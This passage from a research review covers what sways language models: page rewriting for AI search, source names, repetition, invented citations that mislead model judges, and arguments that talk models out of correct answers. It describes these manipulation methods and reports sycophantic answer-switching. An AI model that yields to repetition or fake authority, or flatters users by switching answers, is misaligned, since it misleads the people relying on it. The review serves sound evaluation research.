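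Li and colleagues treat following the passage as the right result, because people often give a model documents to correct its outdated knowledge. But the researchers generated these passages to contradict the model's first answer, whether or not it was correct. GPT-4's resistance would better serve a person whose search has turned up misinformation. Claude 3.5, by contrast, kept its earlier answer only 2% of the time after reading one sentence, but chose "uncertain" 42% of the time.

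Paraphrasing a claim may have less of an advantage over repeating it word for word in newer models. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), two models, Opus and Sol, had to combine reports that partly depended on one another, in a task where probability theory gives an exact answer. In that answer, a reworded copy of an earlier report counts for no more than a word-for-word copy, and Opus and Sol treated the two almost identically. This task is closer to a calculation than to reading a web page, so it does not show that rewording has stopped working in ordinary searches.

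### Rewriting web pages for AI search

Website owners have a commercial reason to want models to use their pages, and rewriting pages for this purpose is called generative engine optimization. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO*. For each search query, they took the top five Google results, had a model rewrite one of them in a particular way, and had GPT-3.5 answer the query using all five pages and cite its sources.

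Aggarwal and colleagues mainly score a page by the share of the answer's words that appear in sentences citing it, with less weight for later sentences. An unchanged page scored 19.3, close to the 20 that each of five pages would get from an equal split. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3, which they do not count as a significant improvement.

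The visibility score does not depend on whether the added material is true. In one example, the rewritten version of an article about robots at work adds a "staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and its visibility rises by 65.5%. A page's gains also reduce the visibility of other pages. When the researchers added references to all five pages at once, visibility rose by 115% for the page Google had ranked fifth and fell by 30% for the page it had ranked first.

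*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of these rewrites again with newer models and more kinds of search, and measured how many places earlier or later the answer cited the page. The table compares the two studies, using the *C-SEO Bench* results for GPT-4o-mini on general web questions and on debates.

| Change to the page | Visibility score in Aggarwal and colleagues (unchanged page: 19.3) | Places gained in Puerto and colleagues, web questions | Places gained in Puerto and colleagues, debates |
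|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 27.2 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| Statistics | 25.2 | −0.53 | −0.80 |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 | +0.03 | +0.32 |
| References | 24.6 | +0.03 | −0.15 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Placing the page first in the model's input | Not tested | +0.87 | +1.54 |

Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject showed a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendation and none in question answering. Moving a page to the top of the model's input had a much larger effect than any rewrite. Adding statistics, which was among the best methods in 2023, seemed to move a page down the order, although the significance test covered only gains.

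Puerto and colleagues argue that the two studies do not contradict each other, because a count of words does not measure which source a model prefers. They add that the 2023 scores fall once position is taken into account, but the score for quotations falls only from 27.8 to 27.2, still far above that of an unchanged page. A better explanation may be that quotations and figures gave GPT-3.5 more to write about without leading it to cite the page sooner. The change of model could also account for some of the difference. Neither study measures whether the answer agrees with the page, as a win rate does, and a model can cite a page at length and still reject its conclusion.

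Both studies also use pages chosen in advance, whereas a live search engine has to find them. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected daily answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, mostly to questions about home internet service. They compared pages within the same website so that they would not mistake the site's popularity for an effect of its pages' features. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18% more citations in comparisons across websites, but this advantage disappeared within websites. A page had 15.5% more citations if its best paragraph matched people's questions better by one standard deviation.

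This agrees with the 2024 finding about relevance, but most of the effect seems to arise before the model reads anything. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. The search step explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same site, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%. Chen and Koudas observed existing pages without adding statistics or quotations, so their study does not settle the dispute over rewriting. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, reports low confidence that any legitimate rewrite durably makes a page easier to find across several engines.

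### Do models favour text that a model wrote?

When a model rewrites a page, the fact that a model wrote it may also affect whether models prefer it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several openly available models choose between consumer products, academic papers and films based on descriptions written by people and by models. The models tended to choose the options that a model had described.

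Fluency is one possible cause. Wan and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 Chat slightly favoured passages with low perplexity, meaning that another model could easily predict their wording. Text written by models tends to have low perplexity. But deliberately improving fluency had mixed results. Aggarwal and colleagues found that it raised visibility by 28%, while Puerto and colleagues found no significant gain in any subject.

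Another possibility is that a model may respond better to wording like its own. The product results in *C-SEO Bench* give a faint hint of this. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the new versions, and eight of the ten kinds of change moved a retail product up the list on average when GPT-4o-mini also made the recommendations, but all ten moved it down when Claude 3.5 Haiku made them. Most of these shifts were less than half a place, and the study had no versions written by Claude, so the pattern could just reflect other differences between the two models.

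A model's description may also contain different information from a person's. If it mentions more of a product's selling points, for example, a preference for it would be based on content. To separate the three explanations, a study would need to compare descriptions that state the same facts but are written by people, by the model making the choice, and by a different model.

The preference for model-written text does not seem to carry over to disputed questions of fact. Wan and colleagues had Claude Instant rewrite human-written passages in a more technical, confident or objective style, and the rewrites won no more often than the originals. If models generally favored text because a model had written it, the rewrites should have won more often.

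## Do models favour authoritative sources?

A model may also favour a claim because of who published it, which Wan and colleagues did not test. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of source names separately from that of content. They gave models two records that disagreed about a single fact, named a source for each, and measured how much the names affected the answer.

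Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, companies and events, so no model could have learned the right answers in training. The two tables about Sarah Kim, a small business owner, differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. When no sources were named, models chose the altered value about as often as the original, which suggests that the two were equally plausible.

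The researchers also invented the sources, because a real newspaper's politics and reputation could affect the results. They made up government agencies (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), local newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

### The source preference formula

The model has to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter. They rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. Source preference is the change in the probability of answer A when the sources are named:

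SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. When table A comes from the civil registry and table B from a social media user, the probability rises to 0.80:

0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25

The source names shifted the answer by 25 percentage points. The subtraction removes any preference for A unrelated to the sources. Many of the models strongly favoured either the first or the second table regardless of content, so the researchers also ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

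They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. These models are fairly small by current standards, and their developers have released newer ones.

### Which sources ranked highest

All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one labelled "No source available". The label may exaggerate this effect, since it draws attention to the missing source. When the researchers left the label out, almost all the models still favoured claims from institutions, though less strongly, and naming an individual as the source had mixed effects.

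When both claims had a source, the models overall ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or used numbers instead of letters for the answers.

Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. To check whether the models were just responding to large numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." helped only slightly. Most models also slightly favoured women over men, whereas Schuster and colleagues cite research finding that people give men more credibility.

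The researchers then asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They compared the answers with the models' behaviour for 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models, making 195 comparisons. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts between sources, but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. Relying on stated preferences would therefore overstate how strongly models favour some sources in practice and how much they agree with one another.

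Forcing models to choose between A and B could create preferences that would not appear otherwise. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 3% even with no sources named, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. Eleven models still ranked the sources in the same order. The researchers did not test what the models would do if they could reason step by step or write a full answer.

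### How repetition reverses the ranking

Repeating a weak source's claim once was enough to overturn the models' ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency against social media users in three arrangements. These distinguish a real majority, in which two users agree, from repetition, in which the same record appears twice.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in source preference (percentage points) | Which claim the models favoured |
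|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.90 | Social media |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.17 | Government |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.04 | Social media |

Printing the table twice had almost the same effect whether it was attributed to one user or two. Adding a second user without a second table had little effect. The models therefore responded mainly to the number of copies, and much less to the number of people who agreed.

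A simple calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose the registry is right 90% of the time and each user 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and one of the two dates must be correct. If the registry and one user disagree, the probability that the registry is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86

A second user who independently agrees with the first lowers this to 0.80:

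(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.80

With these numbers, six independent users would have to give the same date to make it the more likely one. Further copies of the same user's table add no information, so the probability should stay at 0.86.

The result fits Li and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 accepted a claim far more often after reading the same sentence three times. Propagandists can exploit this effect, since publishing a claim on many sites is easier than earning a good reputation. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, about a Moscow-based network whose propaganda had reached Western AI tools.

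Instructing the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained one copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, as a student and kept a frozen copy as its teacher. They gave the teacher each conflict without repetition, and the student each conflict both with and without it. Training pushed the student's probabilities towards the teacher's in both cases, with four times as much weight on the repeated version.

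The training examples used newspapers and private people as sources. The test used government agencies and social media users, which the student had not seen in training. The student was also told to consider credibility.

| Test | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for the government claim without repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 points (down 79.2%) | 29.6 → 21.5 points (72.5% kept) |
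| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points (down 78.3%) | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The second row also shows that this model barely favoured the government over social media to begin with, so repetition had only a weak preference to overcome. The training works well in this setting, but Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables before the model reads them would work too. Web pages that repeat a false claim seldom match word for word, and nobody has shown that the training would work on them.

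### The illusory truth effect

Repetition also makes statements seem truer to people, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is processing fluency, since a statement is easier to take in the second time. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the effect in 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3.

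Both groups rated statements such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". In the first phase they rated each one for truth, interest, importance or how cheerful it was. In the second phase they rated a mixture of old and new statements, again on one of the four scales. People and GPT-3 both gave higher truth ratings to statements they had already rated on another scale. Rating a statement for truth the first time did not raise its later truth rating, and seeing a statement before did not raise its ratings for importance or interest.

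The effect may have a different cause in GPT-3 than in people. In people, it can last for weeks. GPT-3 keeps no memory from one prompt to the next, so an earlier statement can affect its rating only if that statement is still in the text being processed. The experiment also had no competing claims or named sources. A 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues is a closer human parallel to the result with government agencies. Schuster and colleagues cite it as evidence that repetition can outweigh source credibility in people too.

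### Real publishers and shops

Invented sources have no track record, so experiments with them cannot show whether models respond sensibly to a real reputation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content, labelled with the names of real outlets, journals and shops.

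The preferences depended on the subject, as they should. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics, but only 19% on computer vision. They chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

Other preferences made less sense. Some models favoured news sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name but only 53% when it was identified by its handle on X, so the model evidently did not connect the two reliably. Khan and colleagues point out that an impostor could exploit such mistakes by adopting a name that resembles a trusted one.

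They also took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event, and asked models to pick one of three articles. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

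Newer models behave similarly. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They first identified which websites each model favoured among items that met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two.

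The models selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects) when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one. They selected the worse item only 2% of the time when the better item came from the favoured site, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

Items from different sites could differ in ways that the list of requirements missed, so Song and colleagues also swapped the web addresses and source names but kept the titles and descriptions the same. The same product gained 27.0 percentage points with GPT-5.6-Luna when it appeared to come from a favoured shop instead of a disfavoured one, and 38.5 points with Gemini 3.7 Flash. For academic papers, the gains were 14.1 and 13.5 points.

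These preferences are partly about brands rather than authority. Ten of the 12 models favoured Booking.com and half of them avoided Expedia, though neither is an authority in the way that a civil registry is. A brand's name, like an authority's, is useful evidence when the text leaves something out. If a listing gives no price, it is reasonable to consider whether the shop is usually cheap, but once the price is given, that reputation should no longer matter. Song and colleagues tested this with five models by adding an identical price to both products. The preference for the favoured shop fell in all five, but often not by much. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, chose the favoured shop 96.4% of the time before the price was added and 93.6% afterwards.

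By this standard, when sources disagree about a date of birth, it makes sense to believe a civil registry over an anonymous account. Registries exist to record births, and the experiment provides no other way to choose. Deference is harder to defend when the content shows which claim is better, or when the institution has an interest in the answer. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but note that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than official sources.

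A source's name is also useful evidence only if the attribution is genuine. The models in these experiments could not check whether the source named above a table had produced it.

### Invented citations and model judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, both to compare systems and to train them. If an invented reference can raise a grade, training could reward models for inventing them.

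*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines authority bias as giving more credibility to statements from authority figures regardless of the evidence. Its example is the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, supported by a reference to page 143 of a nonexistent book on decimal comparison. To measure the bias, Ye and colleagues had a language model judge compare two answers, then added a fake book citation to one and asked again. They call the share of pairs for which the verdict stayed the same the robustness rate. They also cite *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that fabricated citations could make judges less accurate.

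*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes a failed attempt to exploit this bias by adding real references on the same general subject to the end of answers. The judge, GPT-4o mini, did not give higher scores, and it often called the references unnecessary and marked the answer down for them. Loosely related references may be less convincing than a citation for the exact claim in dispute.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. A model added fabricated studies, institutions and academic jargon to the wrong answer in each pair and left the correct answer plain. In a separate set of 500 pairs, the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer.

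| Judge | Wrong answer sounds certain | Wrong answer has invented citations | Invented citations, with a warning about them | Invented citations, after reviewing its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Gemma 4 did no better than guessing when the wrong answer had invented citations. Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on unaltered answers, the natural comparison. But both sets of questions come from the same collection, and the judges did far better on the set with confident wording, so difficult questions are unlikely to explain the low scores. Invented citations seem to mislead these judges much more than a confident tone does.

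Warning the judge about citations in advance worked better than asking it to review its verdict afterwards. In the reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a similar warning not to trust a statement just because an expert made it.

The improvement from a warning may be misleading. In this test only the wrong answers had citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score. A fair test would also include correct answers with genuine references, to see whether the warning helps judges tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them reject any answer with a citation.

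Some models seem to doubt a claim more when it comes with a citation. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims, each with a real citation, an invented one or none. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims from 17.6% to 37.3% for GPT 5.4 mini and from 32.1% to 47.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Khurana and colleagues interpret this as a failure of reasoning under the pressure of authority.

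The results for false claims suggest that an invented citation made some of the models more likely to reject a claim, whether or not it was true. GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B made fewer errors on false claims with a citation than without, whereas a model that deferred to citations would have made more. Some of their doubt may have been reasonable, because half the citations came from a different field from the claim. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini fit the deference explanation better, since they made more errors on false claims when a citation was added.

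Attributing an invented article to a leading journal rather than an obscure one made no consistent difference in any of the seven models. Khan and colleagues did find a strong preference for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but their models had to choose between two sources, whereas Khurana and colleagues presented one claim at a time. A journal's reputation may affect a model mainly when the model can compare the journal with another source.

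## Which arguments change a model's answer?

Users who disagree with a chatbot often give it reasons to change its answer. Researchers have used two main methods to study which reasons work. Some argue against a model's correct answers to factual questions. Others have two advocates argue opposite sides of a question in front of a model that acts as judge.

### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

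*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven persuasion strategies on 1,919 simple facts, each paired with a false alternative. For example, one fact is that Eugen Roth worked in Munich, and the false alternative is Paris. A model used one of the strategies to write a paragraph supporting the false version, then read it and completed the fact. The table shows how often the model gave the false version. The GPT-4o figures are approximate because they combine separate rates for four subjects.

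| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, memorable wording | 41% | 53% | 76% | 30% |
| Repetition in different words | 26% | 55% | 73% | 23% |
| Presenting the information as scarce | 42% | 46% | 69% | 23% |
| Authority | 33% | 42% | 61% | 20% |
| No particular strategy | 29% | 44% | 68% | 19% |
| Predicting how the listener will feel | 26% | 43% | 69% | 19% |
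| Sound reasoning | 32% | 41% | 65% | 17% |
| Many shallow arguments | 24% | 48% | 70% | 17% |

Clear, memorable wording ranked first or second for every model. An instruction to reason soundly helped only with Llama, by less than three points. Flattery made all four models less likely to accept the false version.

These results do not show that wording sways models more than reasons do. There are few good reasons to believe a false claim, so the instruction to reason well may have produced only weak arguments. The instruction about wording also suggested repeating the key message, so some of its success may come from repetition. Each model responded to arguments it had written itself, so Falcon's high rates could mean that it is easily persuaded or that it writes persuasively.

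The best strategy also depended on the fact. GPT-4o accepted that Roth worked in Paris after an appeal to authority but not after a long list of arguments. The reverse happened with the false claim that a British artists' society has Thai as its official language. These are only two examples, but success rates also vary by subject. On facts about people, Llama accepted the false version 40% of the time after an appeal to authority and 22% after many arguments. On everyday subjects, Qwen accepted it 19% of the time after an appeal to authority and 39% after many arguments.

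Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, argued with models for up to four turns over yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. GPT-4o wrote logical, credibility and emotional appeals for the wrong answer, and a fourth approach just repeated the wrong claim. After each turn, the researchers asked the model the question again in a separate prompt, so the result did not depend on how politely the model had replied to the argument. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed the same through all four turns, averaged over the four approaches.

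| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

All six models did much worse on medical research than on general knowledge, where every model except Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B kept at least 45% of its answers. Larger models were not always more resistant, since the smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one on two of the three subjects. The averages don't show which appeal changed the models' answers.

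Huang and colleagues also added tactics to the four approaches, which gave better evidence of what works. Rewriting the messages to include statistics made models *more* resistant in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Adding a note that presented the speaker as someone in authority made them less resistant in 12 of the 18, though Mistral became more resistant on all three subjects. A human reviewer found that some of the invented statistics contradicted each other, which would weaken them, so the results only tentatively suggest that rank persuades models better than statistics do. All six models are old by current standards, and most are small.

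### Two advocates and a judge

A courtroom is a harder test than a one-sided conversation because a judge hears both sides. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge dissented. They treat a dissent as a sign that competent experts can disagree about the answer.

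GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The 20 judges came from about a dozen models, most of which ran with both more and less reasoning.

Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, each should win half its trials if the quality of the arguments makes no difference. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from this. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

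p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, p is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 to p gives the better advocate's win rate. All 20 judges were persuadable to some degree. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. The strongest was usually GPT-5.1 and the weakest GPT-4o.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count the points in each submission and label the first, last and main ones. Each label showed whether the point relied on the text of the law, its purpose, its fit with the rest of the legal system, or precedent. All four advocates most often opened with the text and closed with the purpose. Three of them made purpose their main argument in 55 to 66% of submissions. GPT-5.1 did so in only 36%, and made the text its main argument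 almost as often.

The number of points was a statistically significant predictor of success for 12 of the 20 judges. Ten favoured more points, and the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro favoured fewer. The effect was strongest in the Qwen judges, whose coefficient of about 0.33 means that one extra point would raise an even chance of winning to

e^0.33 / (1 + e^0.33) = 1.39 / 2.39 = 58%

The same calculation gives 44% for Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning. A simpler comparison, based on how often the side with more points won, was significant for only eight judges.

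The word limit complicates this result, because an advocate who makes more points has less room to develop each one. The number of points may also reflect an advocate's general style. Claude made the most points as an advocate, and three of the four Claude judges significantly favoured more points. Gemini made the fewest, and the Gemini 3 Pro judges favoured fewer, so some judges may prefer writing like their own. The number of points doesn't explain the largest gap between advocates, since GPT-5.1 averaged 3.8 points and GPT-4o averaged 3.7. Points are also hard to count. Two human annotators agreed on the number in only one of 50 submissions.

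Using more than one type of argument helped slightly with 15 judges, but the effect was significant for only three. Submissions based mainly on the text of the law won more often than those based mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis caution that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, so a weak position may cause both the choice of argument and the loss. Opening with a precedent was also associated with winning overall, probably because a side with a good precedent has a better case.

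The researchers also tried to separate legal substance from presentation more directly, by having an advocate argue against a copy of itself. One copy had a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case, and the other had only the facts and the legal question. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, which paired two advocates with four judges. Its win rates ranged from 51 to 68%, and only one was statistically significant by itself. GPT-4o gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did, which makes sense if GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, had missed more of the good arguments. Substance therefore seems to matter to these judges, but the study doesn't show how much of an advocate's success it explains.

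### Can models tell a strong argument from a weak one?

A judge that favours the better advocate must be responding to some difference between the arguments, but that difference may not be their strength. Rescala and colleagues reported in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) that models did about as well as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Matching people is a modest standard, because people often disagree about which argument is stronger. On a similar task, the models in Hoang and colleagues' study did only somewhat better than chance.

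Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and choose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates and the model judges rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest. The models may have been responding to something the graduates considered unimportant. But the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their choices do not provide a firm standard.

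A judge that recognises the stronger argument should choose the same side when the order of the two arguments is reversed. The researchers tested this in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, where the difference in quality was greatest. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 11% of these trials, GPT-5.1 in 14 to 17%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16 to 18%. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its decision in 58%, roughly the rate expected from random choice.

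This also explains why GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, surprisingly, seemed to be the least persuadable judge in the main experiment. When given only one side's argument, it was one of the easiest to persuade. With two competing arguments, it apparently could not distinguish the better one, so neither advocate gained much advantage. A low persuadability score can therefore mean either that a model already strongly favors one answer or that it cannot follow the arguments.

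### When in a conversation does persuasion happen?

Huang and colleagues recorded the turn at which each answer changed. In the runs that also tracked the models' stated confidence, 62% of all changes came after the first argument. The share was 83% for Llama 3.2 3B but only 19% for GPT-4o-mini, which made about half of its changes after the second argument.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for signs of persuasion in a model's internal activity. As a model reads a conversation, it represents each point in the text as a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies these numbers by learned weights, w, and adds a constant, b. With two possible outcomes, it converts the result to a probability:

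P(persuaded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researchers trained the probe on Llama 3.2 3B's activity as the model processed conversations written by GPT-4o, with about 100 examples of each outcome. They then tested it on two other collections. The first contains conversations of about 20 turns in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. The second contains conversations written by models, usually about 10 turns long.

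In the human conversations, the probe was best at separating persuaded from unpersuaded listeners around turns 8 to 12, which is when people typically said whether they would donate. In the model-written conversations, it did poorly until the last one or two turns. Pleasantries could distort its estimates. In one conversation, its estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when a person refused to donate, then rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!"

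The probe seems to detect when a decision shows in the text, which may be later than when the listener made it. Asking Llama directly whether the listener had been persuaded gave peaks at roughly the same turns, so its internal activity did not reveal an earlier moment of decision. Llama was also reading conversations between others, not being persuaded itself. Decisions come late in the model-written conversations because those dialogues were written with a listener who stays sceptical until near the end. The models in Huang and colleagues' experiment were mostly persuaded much sooner.

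To learn when a model changes its answer, researchers would need to probe that model while someone argues with it. If the probe could predict the change before it appeared in the model's answer, that would be stronger evidence that an internal process leads to the change.

### Updating and yielding

A model that changes its answer may have updated, meaning it changed because the argument gave it good reason to. Or it may have yielded, meaning it would have changed for almost any argument, or simply because someone disagreed. The new answer can be the same in both cases.

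In one example of yielding, Suttle and Lillis asked models to decide each legal case without any arguments, then gave them an argument for the side they had decided against. The argument came either in a fresh prompt or as the user's reply in a conversation that included the model's earlier decision. The table shows how often five of the models switched sides.

| Judge | Argument in a fresh prompt | Argument as a reply to the model's decision |
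|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extended reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, less reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 74% | 46% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 switched three times as often in the second version, even though the argument was equally strong in both. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which they link to post-training. The GPT and DeepSeek models instead tended to stick to a decision once it was in the conversation. This is not proper updating either, because having already given an answer is not evidence that the answer is right.

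Some switches would have happened without any argument. When GPT-5.1 with less reasoning decided the same cases repeatedly without being shown arguments, it departed from its usual answer 11% of the time, more often than it switched after a reply. Tests of persuasion on models, like those on people, therefore need a control condition.

It also needs both true and false targets. In the experiments by Ju and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, the persuader always argued for the answer marked as wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score for resistance. To see why this is a problem, suppose three models each receive arguments against 100 of their wrong answers and 100 of their right ones.

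| Model | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Model A updates fairly well, B changes its answer for nearly everyone, and C rarely changes its answer. A test with only false targets measures only how many right answers change, so it would rank C above A.

Huang and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini more resistant to persuasion by training it on examples of persuasion that had succeeded. The share of answers it kept rose from 60.1% to 98.6%. Instructing the model to maintain correct answers, without any training, raised the share to 95.0%. Either change could have made the model better at detecting bad arguments or only less likely to change any answer. To find out which, the researchers would have to give it good arguments against its wrong answers.

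The arguments for true and false answers should also be matched for length, wording, number of claims and apparent sources, so that the main remaining difference is whether the claims are true. If the persuader writes longer or clearer arguments for true claims, a model that responds only to length or clarity will appear to recognise the truth. Researchers also need weak arguments for true answers, because a model that accepts a correct answer for a bad reason has not updated properly. A message that disagrees without giving a reason would show how much of the change in the model's answers is due to disagreement alone.

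Testing whether arguments lead judges to better decisions requires questions with reliable answers. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases without an agreed answer, so their study cannot show whether decisions improved. They cite work by Tan and colleagues (2025) that uses factual questions to help models distinguish arguments that lead towards the truth from misleading ones.

A final check is whether the model keeps its new answer when the question is reworded. Ju and colleagues found that persuasion succeeded less often in all four models when they paraphrased the question. A model that gives the new answer to one wording and the old answer to another has not consistently changed its view, even if it was counted as persuaded on the first test.

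## Does the number of facts explain why AI persuades people?

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes is the best predictor of how far it shifts people's opinions. Their three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political positions on subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration. The sample of 76,977 came from 42,357 people, some of whom were counted more than once.

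The participants, all adults in the UK, rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the number of claims extracted correlated at 0.87 with the number found by two professional fact-checkers, and the accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with theirs.

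A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by about 3 points more. A conversation has room for more facts, but it also lets the model answer objections, so this comparison alone does not show that facts made the conversation more persuasive.

### Eight instructions to persuade

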